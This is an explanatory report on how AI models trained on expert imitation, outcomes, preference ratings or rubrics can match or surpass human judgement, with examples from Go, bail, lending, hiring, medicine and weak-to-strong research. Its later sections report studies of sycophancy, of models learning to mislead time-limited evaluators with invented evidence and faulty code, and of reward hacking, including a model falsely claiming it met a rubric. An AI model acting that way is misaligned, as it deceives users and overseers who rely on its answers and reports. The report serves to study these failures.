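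Agreement with experts is often the only available test for judgement-heavy tasks, but low agreement can mean either that a model is bad or that it has found something the experts missed. In the bail study, researchers could tell the difference because court records showed which defendants came back. A doctor who sees an unusual recommendation for a lingering cough usually has no such record to check it against.

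Disagreeing with professionals is not in itself a sign of quality. Before training, AlphaGo Zero chose its moves at random, so it would have disagreed with professionals about nearly every move and lost.

### Why games show the largest gap

The studies measure success in different units, so we can't rank their gains exactly. But AlphaGo Zero went from random play to beating a champion-level program 100–0, while the outcome model for bail offered a substantial improvement on ordinary judges. Much of the difference comes from how each model got its results.

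AlphaGo Zero could produce as many results as its computers allowed. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and losing a game harmed nobody. Each result in the bail data required a real arrest and release, followed by a wait to see whether the defendant returned to court, and a court can't release extra defendants just to improve its model.

Go also makes it easy to compare actions. AlphaGo Zero's program contains the exact rules, so its search can try many moves from one position and simulate where each might lead. A bail judge can either release a defendant or detain him, and nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice.

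The bail model also had much less freedom to find a better strategy, because it could only change which of two familiar decisions each defendant got. A court might do better still by reminding defendants of their court dates, but ranking them by risk would never lead to that idea. AlphaGo Zero could try any legal move, and it came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had not known. Its discoveries then changed the games it learned from, whereas the bail records were fixed.

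A model can also gain less from outcome data when the result is harder to predict. In Go, both players see the whole board, and the rules determine what each move does. A defendant may miss court because of an illness or a late bus that no record could have predicted. Even among the riskiest 1% of defendants whom judges released, about 44% came back to court. In the lens model equation, *R*ₑ measures this limit.

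Finally, a game has an agreed winner, while a good hire or a successful treatment would be far harder to define. Even in Go, Silver and colleagues had to choose their scoring rule with care, because people often stop a game once both players can see how it will end, and the usual ways of counting points are not well defined if play stops too early. For training, the researchers used a version of the rules that let the program score any finished game automatically.

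Software repair falls between Go and bail decisions in how well outcomes can be measured. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, automatic tests made results almost as easy to obtain as in a game, but the tests did not measure whether a programmer would still recognise the code.

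## Why is outcome data so often missing or misleading?

Few people who make judgement-heavy decisions have as strong a reason to track the outcomes as a court, which records whether a defendant turned up because it needs to know. Even when people do track outcomes, the results may come too late, cover only some of the cases or measure the wrong thing.

### Late and unrecorded results

Lenders record repayment carefully, but a three-year loan takes three years to repay. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, examined three-year loans made in 2019 alongside applications from 2021 to 2023. A lender choosing among applicants in early 2022 would have had complete results only for three-year loans made before the pandemic, which changed many people's finances.

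Employers often don't record how well their hires perform. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a large American company that hired roughly 500 of 88,666 applicants for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. To measure job performance, they could use mid-year ratings for only 180 people.

### Selective labels

*Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only when people chose a particular option. They affect lending and hiring as well as bail.

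Suppose 500 employees and 500 freelancers apply for loans. The loan officer approves 400 of the employees but only 50 of the freelancers, mostly people who can show her large savings. She doesn't record the savings. (The figures are invented.)

| | Loans made | Loans repaid | Repayment rate in the records | Rate if all 500 had received loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 400 | 340 | 85% | 80% |
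| Freelancers | 50 | 45 | 90% | 63% |

The lender can't see the last column. A model trained on the repayments would rate freelancers as the safer group, and if the lender therefore approved all of them, 37% would default. A model that copied the officer would do better. It couldn't identify the freelancers with savings, but it would learn to reject most freelancers.

Real records can lack outcomes for most cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data on 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub made loans on 53,367 of them, and 16% of the borrowers defaulted. It rejected the other 337,277. People with recorded credit scores below 660 made 46% of the applications but received none of the loans, so the data contain no outcomes for them.

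Doctors face the same problem with heart attacks, because testing is too costly and invasive to use on everyone. In slides on the study with Mullainathan, Obermeyer (2023) reported that 52% of tests in the group the model rated riskiest found a blockage, yet doctors had left 45% of that group untested. The 52% rate may not apply to the untested patients, because doctors may have had good reasons not to test them, such as reassuring symptoms or a normal heart tracing that the model's data did not include.

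### Treatment that changes the outcome

Acting on a prediction can make it look wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a programme that gives extra nursing and appointments to patients whom an algorithm rates as high-risk. If the extra care works, these patients will stay healthier than predicted, and an algorithm retrained on their records could then learn that such patients need no help. Before using health records to judge the algorithm, the researchers had to rule out a large effect of the programme on patients' health that year.

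Predictions can also change who applies or how applicants behave, for example if borrowers learn what raises their score. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where each new model changes the population and the lender then sees results only for the people the model accepts.

### No single measure, and no agreement

Even complete records may not contain what people care about. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health has many dimensions and no single, precise measure captures it. For example, a patient's blood pressure may improve while her pain gets worse.

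People can also disagree about whether a result is good. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) compared programmers' productivity by counting the lines of code they added. But a good programmer might solve a problem in fewer lines, or improve a program by deleting some, so Cowgill counted deletions too. Both measures favoured the same group of programmers, which is reassuring, though a manager who values short programs might still object to counting added lines.

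More data will not settle either of these problems. Researchers have made more progress with selective labels.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

In the lending example, suppose a second officer sees 500 similar freelancers and approves 250, of whom 175 repay. If she approves everyone the first officer would have approved, 130 of her 200 extra loans are repaid. The freelancers only she would accept therefore repay 65% of the time, compared with 90% in the first officer's records.

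The study of New York judges used this kind of comparison. The method depends on decision-makers receiving similar cases, which is most convincing when cases are assigned at random. It also can't cover applicants whom even the most lenient officer rejects. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends the idea from evaluating decisions to training a model on them.

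### Bounding what nobody saw

Researchers can also calculate the lowest and highest values the true rate could have, given the missing results. The true repayment rate is 9% if none of the 450 freelancers whom the first officer rejected would have repaid, and 99% if all would have. The second officer's records narrow the range to between 35% and 85%, which is still wide but rules out the 90% that a model would have learned from the first officer.

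For LendingClub, the same calculation gives a default rate of between 2% and 89% among all applicants. Among those with scores of at least 660, the range is still 5% to 76%.

Getting a single figure requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded facts would have had similar results, and that everyone had some chance of acceptance. The first assumption fails for the freelancers with savings, and the second fails for LendingClub's applicants below 660. Lenders have long tried to estimate how well rejected applicants would have repaid, but according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), the evidence indicates that their methods work only under narrow conditions.

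Imitating experts can fill some of the gaps in outcome data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using experts' decisions in place of missing outcomes where the experts decide consistently. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a similar method in simulations based on child-maltreatment hotlines, where outcomes are known only for calls that staff decide to pursue. Combining consistent decisions with recorded outcomes gave the best results in every case except the one in which the method was known to fail. However, the method would also preserve any error that the experts share.

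### Trying uncertain options on purpose

The most direct remedy is to accept some people who would normally be rejected. If the first officer had lent to a random 40 of the freelancers she rejected, about 24 would have repaid. The lender would have learned roughly how risky the group is, at the cost of about 16 bad loans.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates this to *bandit* problems, named after slot machines, in which a player sees the result only of the option chosen. The player has to balance *exploitation* (using the option that looks best so far) against *exploration* (trying others to learn about them). Exploration is easy in some fields. A trader who decides against buying a cryptocurrency can still watch its price, but an employer has to interview or hire an applicant to find out how good they are. Two studies of résumé screening show how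 much employers might learn by doing so.

### Recruiters' inconsistency as an accidental experiment

Cowgill's model explains how an algorithm can learn to correct recruiters' bias even if nobody experiments deliberately. A recruiter can interview one of two candidates. The first has an unusual background and would pass the interview with probability *p*₁. The second is more conventional and would pass with a lower probability, *p*₀. The recruiter earns a bonus *r* if the chosen candidate passes, but also gets a hidden satisfaction *b* from choosing the conventional one. Her mood, the weather and other accidents add a random amount η, positive or negative, to the appeal of the unusual candidate. She chooses the unusual candidate when

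*r* · *p*₁ + η > *r* · *p*₀ + *b*

This happens with probability *q*. The model assumes that *q* is at most one half, so she chooses the weaker candidate at least as often as the stronger one.

An engineer then trains an algorithm to predict who gets a job offer, counting everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. The algorithm's estimate is *q* · *p*₁ for unusual candidates and (1 − *q*) · *p*₀ for conventional ones, and it always chooses the type with the higher estimate. The table shows what happens if unusual candidates would pass 60% of the time and conventional ones 30%.

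| How often recruiters choose the unusual candidate | Estimate for unusual candidates | Estimate for conventional candidates | Pass rate of recruiters' choices | Pass rate of algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | 42% | 60% |

With no noise in the recruiters' choices, the algorithm copies their bias exactly. With a little noise, it does worse than they do, because it removes the accidental choices that sometimes gave the better candidate a chance. Once recruiters choose the unusual candidate more than a third of the time, the algorithm starts to favour that candidate and does much better than they do. Larger mistakes need less noise to correct. If conventional candidates passed only 10% of the time, the algorithm would change its preference once recruiters chose the unusual candidate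 more than one time in seven.

Noise only made decisions worse in the earlier examples, but here it also produces information, because it leads recruiters to try candidates they would normally reject. Cowgill therefore warns that very consistent experts may provide poor training data if they are also biased. An employer who replaces inconsistent recruiters with a consistent algorithm loses these accidental experiments, which would have helped to train the next algorithm.

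The turning point depends heavily on treating uninterviewed candidates as failures. If the engineer used only interviewed candidates, the algorithm could learn the true pass rates of 60% and 30% with any amount of noise, given enough records. Li and colleagues train their models this way. They cite evidence that treating uninterviewed candidates as failures tends to produce more bias against racial minorities.

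Cowgill also assumes that the accidents have nothing to do with the candidates' quality. If recruiters chose unusual candidates only when they had some unrecorded strength, the algorithm would overrate the rest, as it did with the freelancers. If interviewers are also biased, noise in selecting candidates may not be enough. In the example, no amount of noise would help if interviewers failed more than half of the unusual candidates who deserved to pass.

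### The coin-flip interviews

Cowgill tested an algorithm of this kind at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained it on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get an offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and picked out roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%.

Half of these 800 candidates, chosen at random, were automatically offered an interview, while recruiters screened the rest as usual. Interviewers didn't know about the experiment. About 80% of the automatic group were interviewed, and most of the others in that group had withdrawn. In the group screened by recruiters, about 50% were interviewed. For every 30 extra interviews, about 11 more candidates passed, so the pass rate was 37% among candidates whom the algorithm selected but recruiters would have rejected.

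These candidates were 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than those both the algorithm and the recruiters chose, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, judging by the code they added and deleted. They often lacked a degree from an elite college, a referral or previous experience.

The experiment is strong evidence that the algorithm found good candidates whom recruiters missed, at least at this company, but weaker evidence that noise in recruiters' decisions explains how it found them. Cowgill reports that the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters usually rejected but judged inconsistently, as the model predicts. However, the section of the 2020 draft meant to present the evidence on noise is blank.

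### An algorithm that explores

Li and colleagues compared ordinary prediction with deliberate exploration. Recruiters at the company they studied rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on those from the next 16 months.

The ordinary algorithm estimates each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and picks those with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty:

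score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The score is roughly the top of the range in which the true chance probably lies. Suppose one applicant resembles many past ones and has an estimated chance of 20%, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Another has an unusual background and an estimated chance of 15%, with an uncertainty of 8 points. Their scores are about 26 and 31, so the algorithm interviews the second. If applicants like the second then do badly, their estimates and uncertainty bonuses fall, and the algorithm stops choosing them.

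| Who chose the applicants | Share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The exploring algorithm was not told to favour them, but it gave them slightly larger bonuses on average because their records were less common in the data. When the researchers hid race and gender from it, the share of Black and Hispanic people among its choices fell to 14%, which was still higher than among the recruiters' choices. A quota that made the ordinary algorithm match the racial mix of the applicants did much worse on hiring, as only about 10% of the people it chose would have been hired.

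The hire rates for the algorithms are estimates because of selective labels: the old records had no interview results for applicants whom only an algorithm would have chosen. The researchers inferred these results from similar applicants who were interviewed. This inference is more defensible than it would be for doctors, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the recorded facts.

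The researchers also checked whether recruiters had private information by comparing them with one another, since the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters could spot unrecorded strengths, the strict ones should have chosen people who did better at interview, but they didn't. The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. About 8.5% of those with high scores from either algorithm were hired, compared with about 6% of those with low scores. These differences favour the algorithms, but they are small and, given the reported margins of error, could be due to chance.

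Li and colleagues also trained a model to predict which applicants recruiters would interview, and compared it with the ordinary algorithm, which learned from later results. Both models ranked the applicants who had been interviewed. Of those whom only the imitation model ranked in the top half, 7% were hired, compared with 17% of those whom only the ordinary algorithm ranked there.

The exploring algorithm did not hire better people than the ordinary one during the test, and neither showed clear signs of learning. This is partly because they could learn only from applicants whom the real recruiters had also interviewed. In a simulation where Black applicants became steadily stronger, the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner because it was already selecting more of them for interviews. A live trial would be a better test of whether the benefits of exploration outweigh its drawbacks.

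### A job offer is also an opinion

Both studies treat an offer or a hire as the outcome, but these are human judgements too. At the company Li and colleagues studied, interviewers grade candidates on qualities such as technical skill and "cultural fit", then vote. If interviewers undervalue some kind of candidate, an algorithm that predicts their votes will also score those candidates too low, and exploration will only measure the interviewers' opinion more precisely. The researchers accept this and say their results show whether algorithms can improve hiring by the company's own standards.

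An interviewer's opinion is still probably more informative than a recruiter's first impression. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, while interviewers may spend several hours with a candidate. Training on the interviewer's opinion brings the algorithm closer to the outcome that matters, but that opinion is only a proxy for the outcome.

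Cowgill's productivity figures suggest that the benefit lasts after hiring. The evidence from Li and colleagues is more limited. Among the 180 workers with ratings, those whom recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get the top rating. Algorithms trained to predict offers did better, but the predictions of those trained to predict hires had no clear relationship with the ratings. Managers gave the ratings, so this evidence also depends on human opinion.

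### When a proxy is worse than copying people

Suppose a clinic counts coughing patients as cured if they don't come back within eight weeks. In the example from the start of this report, 70% of patients recover if they switch their blood-pressure drug, 40% if they use an inhaler and 35% if they wait. If another 5%, 20% and 45% respectively are still coughing but go to a different clinic, the first clinic's records will show success rates of 75% for switching, 60% for inhalers and 80% for waiting. A model trained on these records would recommend waiting for every patient, and 35% would recover, compared with 48.5% if it copied the doctors' mix of treatments.

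The doctors make mistakes, but they are at least trying to cure people, whereas the model is trained to keep people from coming back and will use any treatment that achieves this. More data would only increase its confidence that waiting is best.

The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows how a reasonable proxy can fail. Hospitals use tools of this kind to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, and industry estimates suggest that the tools score about 200 million Americans a year. This algorithm predicts medical costs as a proxy for need. That choice is reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already have the data, and saving money is one of the programme's aims.

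The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they faced barriers to getting care and were treated worse when they got it. The algorithm therefore rated them as healthier than they were. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Removing this gap would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

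The researchers tested how much the choice of proxy mattered by training new models on the same patients to predict either costs or active chronic conditions. They then simulated filling the programme's places using each model, and compared the results with the patients who had actually enrolled.

| How patients were chosen | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions covered |
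|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Predicting costs was slightly worse than the actual enrolment decisions at including Black patients, but better at finding people with many illnesses. Predicting health did better than either on both measures. Whether the cost proxy was worse than copying people so depends on what the programme is for. The comparison with actual decisions is imperfect, because doctors had seen the original algorithm's scores and other rules affected who could enrol.

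A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it can miss illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. But the researchers found the same racial gap in laboratory results and blood pressure, so the gap is unlikely to be just a result of how conditions were counted.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to train a version that predicted a combination of health and cost instead. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this gap by 84%, using the same patient records and training method.

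## Does training on expert ratings get past the limits of copying?

When outcome data are missing or misleading, developers can still train a model on experts' ratings of answers. The model can outperform those experts if they are better at judging answers than at producing them. But it learns to produce whatever answers they favour, so it is limited by their mistakes in judging.

### From comparisons to a reward model

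In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers. This *reward model* takes a question and an answer and outputs a score that predicts people's preferences.

A common formula links the scores to people's choices. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that someone prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

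Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same objective as in imitation, except that the model predicts the rater's preference instead of the doctor's treatment. A reward model is therefore a model of the raters and, like Goldberg's models of clinicians, it can remove some of their noise but keeps the errors they share.

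The language model then writes several answers to each question, often eight or sixteen. The algorithm raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

### Replacing one score with a list of criteria

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with a weight for each. A second language model, the grader, checks which criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the reward by dividing the total weight of the criteria met by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those for avoiding a common mistake 0.9.

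A rubric for the coughing patient might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the blood-pressure drug as a possible cause | 1.0 | Yes |
| Says when she should come back | 0.7 | No |
| Explains how long the cough may take to clear | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids antibiotics without signs of infection | 0.9 | Yes |

The answer scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66, and scoring it doesn't require knowing whether she recovered. A software test is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion that a program can check.

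Experts can write rubrics themselves. For *LexRubric*, a 2026 test of legal answers, lawyers and doctoral researchers agreed on standards for eight kinds of situation, such as urgent procedural advice, then wrote criteria to fit the facts of each question. *LexReward* (2026) uses a classification of what makes legal work good to produce rubrics and preference data for a reward model. Language models can also write rubrics from experts' answers or published papers, which is much cheaper than having experts write them.

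### Recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one

Suppose a model is right on 30% of its attempts at a question. If the attempts are independent, at least one of four will be right 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). If an evaluator picks a right answer 90% of the time when there is one, the chosen answer will be right 68% of the time, even if she couldn't have produced it herself.

Researchers call the difference between producing and recognising answers the *generation-verification gap*, but measure it differently. One measure is the improvement from 30% to 68%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) instead measures the remaining shortfall between 68% and 76%, which a perfect evaluator would eliminate.

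Training can then make the model more likely to give the answers chosen this way. In the ideal case, the model would be right 68% of the time on its first attempt, and a second round would bring it to about 90%. If the evaluator always misjudges the same tenth of questions, further rounds can't help, because training reinforces wrong answers on those questions. If her mistakes are random, she will still usually prefer right answers to wrong ones, and the model could eventually do better than 90%.

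The benefit of extra attempts also depends on whether the model's mistakes vary between them. If it always fails on the same 70% of questions, four attempts are no better than one, because the evaluator has no correct answer to pick for those questions.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues tested the idea on short stories. A small language model wrote several stories for each prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, preferred these picks to the small model's ordinary stories more than half the time, and did so more often when the small model had more stories to choose from. They then trained the small model using its own comparisons and a list of criteria for good fiction. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. People supplied the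 criteria but did not rate any stories during training.

Recognising a good answer isn't always easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no such advantage on a set of factual questions, and another that found cases where models were better at producing answers than at checking them. Treating a cough is probably a mixed case. A doctor can easily notice that a plan ignores the blood-pressure drug, even if she might have forgotten it herself on a busy day. But if she wrongly believes inhalers help, she will favour them both when she reads a plan and when she writes one.

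### Rubrics compared with copying

Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of training on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a small open model on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
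| Grader gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Training with rubrics worked much better than copying, and rubrics written by a model were about as useful as the physicians' own if the model was given reference answers. But the test favours rubric training because it uses rubrics to score answers. The researchers also used the same grader, GPT-4o-mini, in training and in their HealthBench evaluation, so part of the gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly.

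*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) found that copying could make a model worse. The researchers used a language model to extract a research goal, a rubric and a reference plan from each of thousands of scientific papers. A small model's plans initially met 12.0% of the rubric criteria. After the model learned to copy the reference plans, the figure fell to 3.4%, because it picked up their style but ignored requirements stated in the goal. Training with rubric scores as the reward raised the figure to 29.7%, above the reference plans' 24.1%. The reference plans were a language model's summaries and left out important details, so the higher score doesn't mean the trained model planned better than the scientists.

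Goel and colleagues also asked 25 machine-learning specialists to compare plans that a larger model wrote before and after rubric training. The specialists preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average mark of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the earlier plans. They thought the trained model's plans would lead to better results, but usually found them less feasible. Nobody carried out the plans, so this too is evidence about expert opinion.

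### Errors that raters share

A reward model trained by physicians who overrate inhalers will overrate them too, and hiring more such physicians would only make it more confident.

A well-studied example is *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people prefer answers that accept what they already believe, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the tendency. A patient who says she must have asthma might therefore get advice about inhalers.

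The bias in actual ratings seems fairly modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can also bias raters in the same direction, and then checking whether they agree won't remove the bias. If they are all hurrying, for example, they may all favour answers that look thorough at a glance.

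### Answers that persuade without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes answers better or only more convincing. They used reading questions and programming problems with known solutions. For the reading questions, they trained a model to score well with reward models that predicted human judgements. For programming, they rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly ran a few simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

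Training raised the share of answers that evaluators accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The trained model sometimes invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively. The programming model wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests, and its code was harder to read.

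The time limits made these evaluators easier to mislead, and experts with more time would presumably catch more errors. But the passage contained the evidence the evaluators needed to reject a wrong answer. Doctors often lack such evidence, because a patient's notes may not show which of two plausible treatments will fail.

### Gaming the grader

Reinforcement learning can also find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, which researchers call *reward hacking*. As *RubricArmor* (2026) reports, Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that training against a reward model eventually makes answers worse, as judged by a more reliable reward model.

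*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the fault lies with the grader or the rubric. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and checked the grading with a panel of three leading language models. Early in training on the medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met. By the end, it rejected 65%. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

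Better grading did not solve the problem. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

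Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding faults or getting facts right. An expert who can list what a good answer should mention still can't list every way it might mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the panel's judgements are also opinions, produced by language models.

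*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which a model increasingly claimed during training that its answer satisfied the rubric, even when the required explanation was missing.

Developers can limit how much a model exploits its grader. Goel and colleagues noticed that after about 120 training steps their grader's scores kept rising, while a stronger grader's scores no longer showed the same improvement. They had limited plans to 750 words and used the version from step 100, and these choices may be why human experts still preferred the results. In their fiction experiment, Motwani and colleagues added a new criterion every 100 steps, before the model could exploit the old ones for long, and the model kept improving for over 1,000 steps. A similar schedule improved a model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed set of criteria.

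*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 12 graders on HealthBench and reached the more optimistic conclusion that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two views may be compatible, because scattered grading errors should mostly cancel out, whereas a model can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern.

### How far do experts agree?

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, so removing unusually strict or lenient raters would reduce disagreement only slightly. Differences between criteria explained another 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or was noise.

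Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that raters disagreed, but genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Giving raters fuller information could reduce disagreement a little, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Ratings should therefore be useful for steering a model away from poor answers. They are probably less useful for choosing between two decent treatment plans, which is where a model needs help once it is about as good as its raters.

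Agreement was similar in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where physicians agreed 80–89% of the time on whether an answer was correct. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.56 and 0.66. The language models that judged research plans for Goel and colleagues scored 0.30 against the human experts on the same scale.

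Averaging several raters' scores reduces the noise, but a reward model may still fail to learn what the raters value. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested standard reward models on pairs of texts that didn't differ in grammar, factual accuracy or length. The models picked the text people preferred 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance, although such models reach 95% on more objective tests. Reward models that generated written reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%. A reward model built for *LitBench* (2025) from Reddit users' votes on stories matched people's preferences 78% of the time, but only about 60% of the time on newly generated stories.

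### Can weak raters train a stronger model?

Raters may eventually have to judge models that know more than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small language model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the larger model achieved:

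performance gap recovered = (larger model's score − small model's score) / (ceiling − small model's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the small model scores 60%, the larger model scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the larger model has recovered half of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling.

A model from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. Rewarding it for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But it usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which answers people would prefer, as a reward model does.

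With unlimited data, plain training would make the larger model reproduce the labels exactly, mistakes included, and it would recover nothing. In practice, the training was short and the larger model had already learned much of what it needed in pretraining, so the labels mainly showed it which task to do. Mediocre ratings might similarly bring out medical knowledge a model has picked up from textbooks, but they can't supply knowledge it lacks.

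Later work supports this explanation. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models could learn from weak supervision in fields that their pretraining had covered well, but not in others. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concluded that the supervisor must be fairly good and that too much training makes the stronger model copy its errors.

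In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. On a test of chat preferences, the best method tuned by the human researchers recovered 23% of the gap, and the agents found one that recovered 97%. The agents' method also worked on mathematics and programming, though another of their methods failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

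The agents could also check their methods against the correct labels as often as they liked, which is impossible for a task without known answers. In the chat test, the "correct" labels were recorded preferences. Recovering the whole gap would mean predicting those preferences as well as a model trained on them directly, even where the preferences were mistaken.

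## Can training on results improve judgement where few results exist?

When a program can check whether an answer is right, training doesn't need expert ratings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards bases the score on that check instead of a prediction of what raters would prefer. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Some developers have tried to extend it to judgement by collecting outcomes that are already known, such as whether a predicted event happened. Others hope that a model trained on checkable problems will also reason better about problems that nobody can check.

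### Verifiable rewards in mathematics and code

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times and gets the right answer four times. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, so the four right answers are above the average and training makes them more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this training can help, and its first successes come mostly from what it learned by imitation.

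*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes proofs a computer can check, learned from both human examples and results. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated another hundred million by practising with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

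In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found while working with Claude. It extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that mathematicians announced a separate proof of that version, made without AI, on the same day. Claude can't have copied the proof, because no human text contained one. But we can't tell from the result how much outcome training contributed, since a mathematician took part and Claude had also learned from a great deal of human mathematics.

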